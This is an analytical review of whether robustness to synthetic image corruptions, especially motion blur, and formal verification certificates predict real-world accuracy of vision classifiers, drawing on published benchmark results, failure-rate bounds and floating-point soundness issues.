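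The function β is a straight line fitted to the accuracies of 78 networks trained on the standard data with no special effort at robustness. Each accuracy p is first converted to ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is about as large as one from 90 to 93.

For example, EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which was trained with 300 million extra images, classifies 88.3 per cent of the original test images correctly. The line predicts an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on ImageNetV2. The actual accuracy is 80.8 per cent, so the effective robustness is 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points, which was among the better results.

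A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the accuracy on the shifted test with the method minus the accuracy without it. A useful method should improve both measures.

### Synthetic gains that did not carry over

Many networks had high effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, but few had any on ImageNetV2. Among the networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two was 0.24, so robustness to synthetic corruptions accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was about zero for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and higher for single frames from two video collections (0.61 and 0.52).

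The results for motion blur alone are similar. For images blurred in memory, its correlation with effective robustness is 0.20 on ImageNetV2, 0.51 on the first video collection and −0.02 on ObjectNet. For the published ImageNet-C files, which also went through JPEG compression, the correlations are 0.32, 0.58 and 0.25. Because the correlations depend this much on which blurred images are used, small differences between them mean little here.

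None of these natural tests isolates blur, and the people who cleaned the video collections even checked that the subjects were not very blurry. Taori and colleagues therefore showed that robustness to synthetic corruptions does not bring robustness to natural change in general, but not that robustness to synthetic blur fails to predict robustness to real blur. They say that robustness to particular corruptions might still predict robustness to particular natural shifts.

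One of their tests, which resembles local robustness, counts a network as correct only if it correctly classifies a video frame and every one of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Networks trained against adversarial pixel noise had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test for one collection. But this training lowered accuracy so much that ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on average than the ordinary version. Although they were more consistent from frame to frame, an engineer who wanted correct answers would have been better off with the ordinary network.

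### A thousand real blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They then compared error rates on these photographs with error rates on the four blurs in ImageNet-C: defocus, glass, motion and zoom.

The table shows some of the results, as percentages of images misclassified. AugMix alters the training images with random mixtures of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing the number of colour levels. DeepAugment passes the training images through another network whose internal calculations have been deliberately disturbed. Neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

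| ResNet-50 with | Clean images | Synthetic motion blur | Mean of four synthetic blurs | Real blurry images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9 | 61 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on ten times more images | 22.4 | 53 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 46 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 51 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 39 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 72 | 74 | 71.6 |

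The two kinds of blur rank the networks similarly. Over all ten networks tested, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.87, and it rises to 0.94 without the adversarially trained network, an outlier. (The published row for the largest network, ResNet-152, gives 67, 81, 66 and 74 for the four blurs but a mean of 58. The four figures match its scores relative to AlexNet, so only the mean appears to be an error rate, and the correlation uses that.)

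The best network, trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, has an error rate on real blur 7 points lower than the ordinary network's. Its error rate on clean images is slightly higher, so clean accuracy does not explain the improvement. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so a 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the networks with error rates between 54.2% and 54.8% are too small to interpret.

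Error on synthetic blur predicts the ranking of networks on real blur much better than it predicts the size of an improvement. Combining the two methods cut the error on synthetic blur by 20 points and the error on real blur by 7. Across the nine networks without adversarial training, each point less error on synthetic blur is associated with about a third of a point less on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That is fair for choosing between networks, but the gains on synthetic blur overstate the gains on real blur.

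The photographs also have no sharp counterparts, so some of the 58.7 per cent error may come from odd framing, poor light or small objects, which better robustness to blur would not fix. A search for "blurry" returns photographs with camera shake and photographs with missed focus, so the test can't show how well robustness to synthetic motion blur predicts robustness to real motion blur.

### The same network in both studies

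Taori and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. It averaged 58.3 per cent accuracy on the synthetic corruptions, compared with 41.6 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1, compared with −0.8. The model therefore gained almost 17 points on synthetic corruptions, 7 points on real blur, and less than 1 point of effective robustness on new photographs.

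This makes sense if a gain in robustness carries over only when the real change damages an image in the same way as the synthetic one. Real and synthetic blur both remove fine detail. ImageNetV2 changes which objects appear and how people photographed them, and training on images with damaged detail helps little with those changes. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit with shopfronts from Google StreetView. Moving from North American to French shopfronts roughly doubled the error of an ordinary ResNet-50, from 27.2 to 56.7 per cent. AugMix lowered the error on French shopfronts only to 55.4 per cent, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1 per cent.

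A synthetic corruption doesn't necessarily match the real one it is named after. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how well networks that label every pixel of a street scene score in synthetic and real weather. The table gives the correlations between the two sets of scores.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
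|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |

Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of frost over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow was the best predictor, although it doesn't look like real snow. Looking at samples is therefore an unreliable way to judge a synthetic corruption.

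Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the figure of 0.76 that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions. The low figures for fog and night are a good reason to photograph them anyway. The paper's scores also include performance on clean images, so some of the agreement may only mean that better networks do better in all conditions. The real images cover fog, night, rain and snow, but not motion blur.

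### Choosing the corruptions

If the match between synthetic and real corruptions matters, a benchmark's value should depend on which corruptions it contains. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this with 40 corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They first measured how much training on one corruption helps with another. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50 per cent of its clean accuracy under motion blur, a network trained on motion blur keeps 80 per cent, and a network trained on defocus blur keeps 65 per cent. Training on defocus blur then gives 15 of the 30 percentage points gained by training on motion blur itself, or half. The overlap score for the pair is the average of this share and the equivalent share when a network trained on motion blur is tested on defocus blur.

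Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar overlap scores into six categories: blurs, spatial changes such as rotation, lighting changes, fine-grained damage such as noise, colour changes, and a mixed category. To check the grouping, they measured how much accuracy 21 existing networks lost under each corruption. The accuracy losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones. A network's tolerance of one blur therefore helps predict its tolerance of other blurs, but gives almost no information about its tolerance of colour or lighting changes.

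Researchers built thousands of small benchmarks at random and measured how well each one predicted accuracy losses on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

| Benchmark | Corruptions | Mean correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, three corruptions from each | 6 | 0.67 |
| Three categories, two from each | 6 | 0.69 |
| Six categories, one from each | 6 | 0.72 |
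| Six categories, three from each | 18 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.70 |

Benchmarks predicted better when they covered more categories, included more corruptions and kept the categories equal in size. ImageNet-C did slightly worse than six well-spread corruptions, perhaps because seven of its 15 are noises or blurs. The differences are modest, though, and ImageNet-C was the better predictor for ImageNetV2 (0.86, compared with 0.79 for the 18-corruption benchmarks).

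That correlation of 0.86 looks incompatible with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same kind of comparison. The difference probably comes from clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues measure robustness as the drop from clean to shifted accuracy, and a more accurate network usually has a smaller drop on both tests. They describe their networks as having comparable clean accuracy, but the set runs from ResNet-18 to a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs, and Taori and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of such networks at 69.8 and 84.2 per cent. Effective robustness subtracts the drop expected from clean accuracy, which removes much of this shared trend. The advice on balancing a benchmark may still be right, but the correlations overstate how much synthetic corruptions add to what clean accuracy already predicts.

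For blur, the categories matter more than the benchmark scores, because a verifier that checks only motion blur tests one category out of six. Its results may be informative about other blurs, but they don't measure robustness in general.

### Training on one corruption

Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on one ImageNet-C corruption each and concluded that most became robust only to the corruption they had trained on. The table gives clean accuracy, average accuracy over all the corruptions, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

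| Training images | Clean (%) | All corruptions (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 |
| Motion blur | 67.5 | 38.7 | 1.5 |
| Zoom blur | 61.3 | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.1 |

Training on motion blur alone lowered average accuracy over all corruptions, even though that average includes motion blur. The network gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, but its clean accuracy fell by almost 9 points. If accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls about as fast as clean accuracy, this network is still about 7 points worse there than the ordinary one. Training on a mix of four corruptions worked much better on the synthetic tests but gave almost no gain on ImageNetV2.

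The loss of clean accuracy isn't inevitable. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took a trained vision transformer and trained it a little further on 10,000 corrupted images. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. They trained separate versions for Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, each at three strengths, and tested them on 1,000 new images.

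The original network classified 64.9 per cent of strongly blurred images correctly. Further training on blur with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4 pixels raised this to 72.5, 74.4 and 75.3 per cent respectively. Even the mildest blur produced most of the gain, so training at one strength helps at others. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. But training on blur did not improve accuracy on noisy images, nor did training on noise help with blurred ones.

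Gao and colleagues leave to future work whether robustness transfers within a family of corruptions, such as from Gaussian blur to motion blur. The overlap scores suggest that some transfer exists, and Vasiljevic and colleagues saw it in their older networks. A developer who expects camera shake can therefore hope that training on a few kinds of blur will help with others, but has no reason to expect it to help with low-light noise, which often accompanies blur in real photographs.

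### Changing the settings of a real camera

More recent work varies the lighting and camera settings instead of editing image files. To build the ImageNet-ES dataset, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them. They varied the room light, shutter speed, aperture (the size of the lens opening) and ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal.

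They then gave a ResNet-50 further training on several mixtures of images and measured its accuracy in per cent.

| Further training on | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, with simple digital changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Originals and ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet-ES photographs and all digital changes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

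AugMix and DeepAugment, the pair that helped with real blurry photographs, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. The ImageNet-ES test set comes from only 1,000 original pictures, so the small loss may be chance, but there was clearly no gain as large as the one on ImageNet-C. Training on real photographs raised ImageNet-ES accuracy by about 5 points. Those photographs came from the same studio as the test photographs, so the gain might be smaller with another camera.

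This supports the older conclusion for exposure and sensor noise but provides no evidence about motion blur. Exposures lasted up to 0.4 seconds in the training photographs and 0.25 seconds in the test photographs, but the camera and the screen both stood still, so a long exposure made the picture brighter without adding motion blur.

A screen also gives off its own light, unlike most objects. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a later collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) starts from the principle that no fixed camera setting is best for every scene. A network's robustness to "real images" depends heavily on the camera's settings. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 32.2 per cent of the ImageNet-ES photographs correctly with automatic exposure, and 80.1 per cent with the best manual setting.

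### Do large models change the picture?

The one approach that Taori and colleagues found to help with several natural shifts was training on much larger and more varied data, though the gains were small and inconsistent. Results for newer models also suggest that data matters. Baek and colleagues tested two networks of about the same size: SwinV2-B, trained on standard ImageNet, and a version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million images. Their clean accuracy was close, at 92.0 and 93.6 per cent respectively, but over 27 manual camera settings SwinV2-B averaged 65.6 per cent and DINOv2 averaged 73.9. The difference in clean accuracy alone is unlikely to explain this gap of about 8 points, but the training methods also differed, so data may not be the only cause.

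ImageNet-C was meant to test how networks handle corruptions they had never seen, but large collections of web images contain many blurred photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a huge web collection used to train many vision models. A model trained on LAION may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it saw similar corruptions in training.

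Li and colleagues invented six artificial distortions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models on these distortions and on ImageNet-C, with the classes merged into 16 broad groups. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on the new distortions varied widely. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. But no camera produces such a mosaic, so the new test measures how models cope with strange images in general. For an engineer worried about camera shake, a model trained on plenty of real blur may be good enough.

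Motion blur also still lowers accuracy, even though it is a familiar corruption. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports accuracy on clean images and under synthetic motion blur. CLIP was trained on captioned web images, and SynCLIP, its counterpart in the table, was trained on computer-generated images.

| Model | Clean (%) | Motion blur (%) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
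| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 47.6 | 59 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 67.2 | 80 |
| CLIP | 68.3 | 38.6 | 57 |
| SynCLIP | 55.1 | 16.7 | 30 |

CLIP keeps almost twice the share of its accuracy that SynCLIP does. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* attributes such gaps to the blur and noise that real photographs contain and generated ones lack. But CLIP still loses 30 points, and it keeps no larger a share than ResNet-50, which was trained on far fewer images. Web-scale training therefore doesn't remove the need to test a particular model on the blur it will encounter in use.

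## Does a certificate predict performance in deployment?

The comparisons of real and synthetic corruptions measured accuracy and involved no proofs. To use a certificate as a prediction about a working system, an engineer has to add several assumptions to the proof. Take a car with a camera that reads speed signs, and suppose a verifier has proved that the sign classifier tolerates motion blur on most of a set of test images. The car will read blurred signs as reliably as the certificates suggest only if:

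- the test images resemble the signs that the car will meet;
- the blur that the camera produces belongs to the perturbation set that the verifier covered;
- the program in the car computes the same function as the network that the verifier analysed;
- a correct class leads to correct behaviour.

A car can be less or more reliable than its sign classifier, depending on the software around the classifier. Even a perfect classifier does not help if other software fails to find the sign in the frame. If the car reads each sign in twenty successive frames and takes the majority answer, a few misread frames do not change the result, but a bump in the road could blur all twenty and make most of the readings wrong.

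### A bound on the failure rate

The assumptions about images and blur can be put into numbers. Pick a random image from those that the car will meet and that the network classifies correctly when sharp. Then pick a random blur from those that the camera produces. If the verifier can certify the image and the blur lies in the perturbation set, the network answers correctly. A failure therefore requires an uncertified image, a blur outside the set, or both:

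P(failure) ≤ P(image not certified) + P(blur outside the set).

This bound holds even if the two events are connected, for example because distant signs are both harder to certify and more often blurred. Suppose the verifier certified 39 of 45 images and 20 per cent of real blurs fall outside the set. The bound is then 6/45 + 20 per cent, or about 33 per cent. The true failure rate could be far lower, because the bound counts every uncertified image and every blur outside the set as a failure.

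The bound must also account for images that the network misclassifies even when sharp. The simplest way to do this is to replace its first term with one minus the certified accuracy. If the network classifies 90 per cent of sharp images correctly, its certified accuracy is 0.9 × 39/45 = 78 per cent, and the bound on all errors under blur is 22 + 20 = 42 per cent.

The 45 images are also only a sample. Suppose the verifier certifies 44 of them, leaving 2 per cent uncertified. If the true uncertified share were 10 per cent, a sample of 45 would still contain at most one uncertified image about 5 per cent of the time:

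0.9⁴⁵ + 45 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05.

The engineer can therefore rule out only uncertified shares above about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For 39 certified images, the same method gives an upper limit of about 25 per cent instead of 13, which raises the bound on failures from 33 to 45 per cent. If the 45 cases come from only 15 different images, as in Brückner and Lomuscio's MNIST set, the upper limit on the uncertified share is 18 per cent even when every case is certified.

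Certificates do not reduce the number of images an engineer needs. To show that fewer than one image in 1,000 is uncertified, the verifier has to certify about 3,000 random images without exception. Testing the network directly takes about the same number of random photographs of blurred signs, all read correctly, to show that it misreads fewer than one in 1,000. The photographs are better for estimating average accuracy because they also include everything the blur formula omits.

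Unlike a measured average, the certificates hold for any mixture of blurs within the set. If the car moves from smooth roads to rough ones, an average measured on smooth roads no longer applies. But the uncertified share stays the same, and the bound still holds as long as the engineer updates the share of blurs outside the set.

### Almost every photograph lies outside the set

A figure such as 20 per cent of real blurs outside the set is possible only if images near the set count as inside it. For one image, direction and kernel size, the perturbation set that Brückner and Lomuscio verify is a line segment in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Saving a blurred picture as an ordinary image file rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which can change it by up to 1/510, or about 0.002. That is enough to move the picture off the segment, and noise and the other differences between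 real and synthetic blur move it further. Under the strict definition of the set, close to 100 per cent of real blurs lie outside it, and the bound is uninformative.

One repair is to widen the set to include any photograph whose pixel values are each within δ (delta) of the corresponding values in some picture on the segment. The verifier would then have to cover the whole wider set. Rim, Kim and colleagues fitted a typical noise error of 0.007 to their camera. At that noise level, the largest error among the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph is usually about 0.026, so a suitable δ would be about 0.03, or 8/255.

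*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared certified training methods under equal conditions. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pixel noise of 8/255, without any blur, was 35.4 per cent.

A worst-case proof is also unnecessarily demanding for camera noise, which isn't chosen to make the network fail. An engineer could instead prove robustness to the blur and use sampling to estimate how often realistic noise changes the network's answer. The result would be statistical, but it would apply to pictures that a camera can take.

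### Good performance without a certificate

Certificates can also make a network look worse than it is, because an error at a single blur strength is enough for a non-robust verdict. The dot classifier from the earlier example fails only at strengths above 7/9, but it is non-robust however rarely those strengths occur. If the strengths that occur in use are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it fails about 22 per cent of the time. If weak blur is more common, with a frequency that falls steadily to zero at full strength, the failure rate is (1 − 7/9)², or about 5 per cent.

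Counts at several maximum strengths recover some of this information. Take Brückner and Lomuscio's MNIST counts for 135° blur of size 9, which fell from 42 proofs in 45 cases at strengths up to 0.2 to 13 at full strength. Each proof guarantees correct answers up to its maximum strength, even if the network fails later. If strengths are spread evenly and have no connection with the image, the average accuracy on these cases is at least

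(42 + 35 + 26 + 20 + 13) / (5 × 45) ≈ 60 per cent.

At full strength, 29 per cent of images are certified. But if half of the blurs have strengths below 0.2, a quarter lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and the rest are spread evenly above that, the guaranteed average accuracy is 77 per cent. The actual average may be higher, since a network can misclassify an image at one strength and classify it correctly at a higher one. An engineer who knows roughly how strong the blur will be can learn much more from the counts at every strength than from the count at full strength alone.

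Experiments also show that random changes harm classifiers less than worst-case changes do. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomized smoothing to semantic transformations such as zoom blur. Its classifiers did better on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10, than under attacks tailored to the classifiers. The paper attributes this to the corruptions being random and independent of the model.

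### Do larger certificates go with better accuracy?

Testing whether certificates predict accuracy under corruption requires measuring both on the same networks. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) reports both for seven ways of training a classifier for randomized smoothing. The certificates cover pixel noise within an ℓ2 distance, not blur. The average certified radius is the mean certified distance over the clean test images, counting misclassified images as zero.

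| Training method | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Motion blur (%) | Mean of 15 corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.424 | 76.6 | 66.2 | 64.4 |
| Stability | 0.420 | 73.0 | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4 | 67.2 | 63.7 |
| MACER | 0.531 | 79.5 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| Consistency | 0.552 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| SmoothMix | 0.553 | 77.1 | 69.6 | 67.7 |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

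Certified radius has a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy under motion blur, but clean accuracy, which can be measured without a verifier, has a correlation of 0.75. The correlation for certified radius also comes almost entirely from the two methods with small radii, Gaussian and Stability, and is −0.03 among the other five.

SmoothAdv has a certified radius 28 per cent larger than that of Gaussian training, but it is only 1 point more accurate under motion blur and is 0.7 points less accurate over all corruptions. These small differences mean little, because each motion blur figure comes from 500 pictures and is uncertain by about 4 points. At most, the table supports a rough rule that networks with much smaller certified radii also do worse under blur.

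Comparing networks by certified accuracy can favour the less accurate one. On CIFAR-10 with pixel noise of 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained one network on adversarial examples and another with MTL-IBP, a certified training method that combines adversarial loss with a loss computed from bounds on the network's outputs.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
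|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 88.7 | 72.4 | About 0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 |

The zero is an estimate from ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. The adversarially trained network may be more robust than the MTL-IBP network, since it withstood a strong attack on more images and makes about half as many errors on clean ones. The MTL-IBP network is the better choice for someone who needs proofs, but its higher certified accuracy is no reason to expect fewer mistakes. Mao and colleagues, however, see potential for certified training to improve accuracy on data unlike the training data.

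### Certificates on corrupted images

Certificates can also shrink when the images are corrupted, which matters if an engineer verifies a network on clear pictures but uses it in all weathers. *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers was up to 54 per cent smaller on corrupted CIFAR-10-C images than on clean ones.

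The loss depended on the corruption's spatial frequency, which is how quickly it varies across the image. Noise changes from pixel to pixel and has a high frequency, motion blur is in the middle group, and fog varies slowly and has a low frequency. Certificates weakened least under high-frequency corruptions and most under low-frequency ones.

Training with random pixel noise probably explains this pattern. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, but natural images contain little high-frequency detail, so the noise is strongest there relative to the image. The network therefore trains mostly on high-frequency damage. Sun and colleagues tested this idea by adding single-frequency wave patterns to clean images. With all three training methods they tried, certified radii were small for low and middle frequencies and much larger for high frequencies.

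Networks trained for accuracy under corruption stayed accurate on low-frequency corruptions, so these corruptions are not simply too hard. The weakness also appeared in networks certified with interval bound propagation, so it isn't limited to randomized smoothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that certified models are not ready for deployment, and they reduce the weakness by training on images altered across the whole range of frequencies.

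Jeong and colleagues found that fog reduced the average certified radius of seven classifiers by 48 to 64 per cent, while motion blur reduced it by 12 to 25 per cent. A certified share measured on clear images is therefore likely to be too high for a foggy road, even if the verifier's perturbation set matches the camera's blur perfectly.

All of these studies use standard test images with synthetic corruptions, and none compares certificates with records of failures in deployment. Such a comparison would need several networks with known certified shares running on the same cameras, and a log of the mistakes each network made on blurred frames.

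### When the deployed program is a different function

Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, in which the order of a sum makes no difference. In the standard double-precision format, however, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

A neuron may add thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits the sum among parallel units. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together, and it can vary from run to run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish a verifier that is correct about the exact network from one that is correct about the deployed program.

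Careful rounding in the verifier does not remove this difference. Suppose a neuron computes 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives 2, and every intermediate result is exact, so interval arithmetic in that order returns a range containing only 2. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ loses both ones to rounding and gets 0, which is outside the verifier's range. Szász and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any fixed rounding mode if the machine may use any order. They also prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the lowest possible result.

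They then exploited the gap by inserting sums of this kind into an MNIST classifier. The sums act as hidden switches that make the network give wrong answers when the order or precision of the arithmetic changes. One such network, run on a graphics processor with the software library PyTorch, classified 0.11 per cent of test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received them in batches of ten.

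Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images per network. These included β-CROWN, on which the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds. None of the ten reliably detected the hidden behaviour in the network that responds to precision or in the hardest of the three networks that respond to order.

These results matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the network's supplier, because the supplier could hide such a switch. There is no reason to expect one in a network trained in the usual way. Changing the order of that network's sums normally alters its scores only slightly, so the main risk is a certified margin close to zero.

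A simple precaution is to prove that the margin exceeds some allowance, such as 0.001, instead of zero. If the scores on the car's computer and in the verifier's software never differ by more than 0.00001 in tests, that allowance is ample, but the tests can't prove that larger differences never occur. For a full proof, Szász and colleagues recommend verifying the network with the exact order, precision and rounding rules of the machine that will run it, which requires a machine that always computes the same way. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have known limits.

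### Counterexamples near the boundary

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the input changes the problem by enlarging the perturbation set. One tool could then correctly prove that a network is robust on the original set, while another correctly reported a counterexample just outside it.

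The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the set, but keep a tolerance of 0.0001 for the network's output. Suppose a tool reports a blurred picture as a counterexample, but the organisers' software scores the correct class 0.00005 higher than the wrong one. The tool still receives full points, because its own arithmetic may have put the wrong class ahead. However, the organisers do not use this result to penalise another tool that reported a proof.

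An engineer can make a similar check by running every counterexample on the hardware that the product will use.

### Certified mistakes

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certification does not yet make a model secure, even if the mathematics and the arithmetic are right. Their main point is that a certificate guarantees a stable answer near an input, not a correct one. On a test set, researchers know the correct class and count only certificates for correct answers. In deployment, the correct class is unknown, and an input that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong class. In their extreme example, a classifier gives every input the same class with 75 per cent of the votes, and randomized smoothing certifies all of its answers, although most are wrong.

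Blur can produce certified mistakes without an attacker. Full blur turns the dot (0, 0.9, 0) into the row (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which the toy classifier reads as "no dot". Suppose a verifier then checks whether further blur could change this answer. With zeros beyond the edges, blur of strength z leaves the centre at 0.3 and lowers the left pixel to 0.3 − 0.1z. The margin is

0.3 − (0.3 − 0.1z) − 0.2 = 0.1z − 0.2,

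which is negative at every strength. The verifier therefore certifies "no dot" for a picture of a blurred dot. A certificate computed on a live camera frame covers additional blur, but not the blur already in the frame.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, because they can learn from a certificate how far they have to move from an image. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Attackers can also switch to a kind of change the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotation instead of pixel noise. Users who see the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions, so that certification becomes "security theater".

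Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they think the way researchers present certificates is likely to create a false sense of security. They offer no evidence about how engineers respond to certificates, so this is a plausible prediction rather than a finding.

Several of their objections are weaker for natural blur. An attacker needs only one gap in the protection and will look for it, but camera shake isn't chosen to exploit gaps. If a certificate covers 80 per cent of the blurs that occur, it rules out failures on certified images for those blurs. The objection about certified mistakes applies with or without an attacker.

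### Stated operating conditions

Certificates can be used more modestly, as one piece of evidence about a system within stated conditions. Cullen and colleagues point to two standard frameworks, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both base safety or security on continuous monitoring and many kinds of evidence, of which a certificate would be one.

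Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, similarly argue that regulated industries need formal guarantees under foreseeable operating conditions, which they call the operational design domain. For a camera, these conditions would include its possible positions and movements. This is the view of companies that want to certify or verify such systems, not a regulator's rule. The certificates for Durand and colleagues' own runway classifier would be weak evidence by this standard, because the verifier certified few of its test images.

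For motion blur, the operating conditions could be limits on how fast the camera turns and how long its shutter stays open. In the earlier example of a camera turning at 10 degrees per second, an exposure of 8 milliseconds gave a smear of fewer than 3 pixels. If the network receives that part of the frame without resizing, the relevant certificates are those for kernels of size 3. At dusk, the camera might lengthen the exposure to 30 milliseconds. The smear would then be 9.6 pixels long, which is longer than the largest kernel Brückner and Lomuscio tested.

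While the system runs, the camera records its exposure time and a motion sensor can measure how fast the camera turns. The system could therefore detect when it is operating outside the conditions its certificates cover, and slow down or rely on another sensor until it is back within them.
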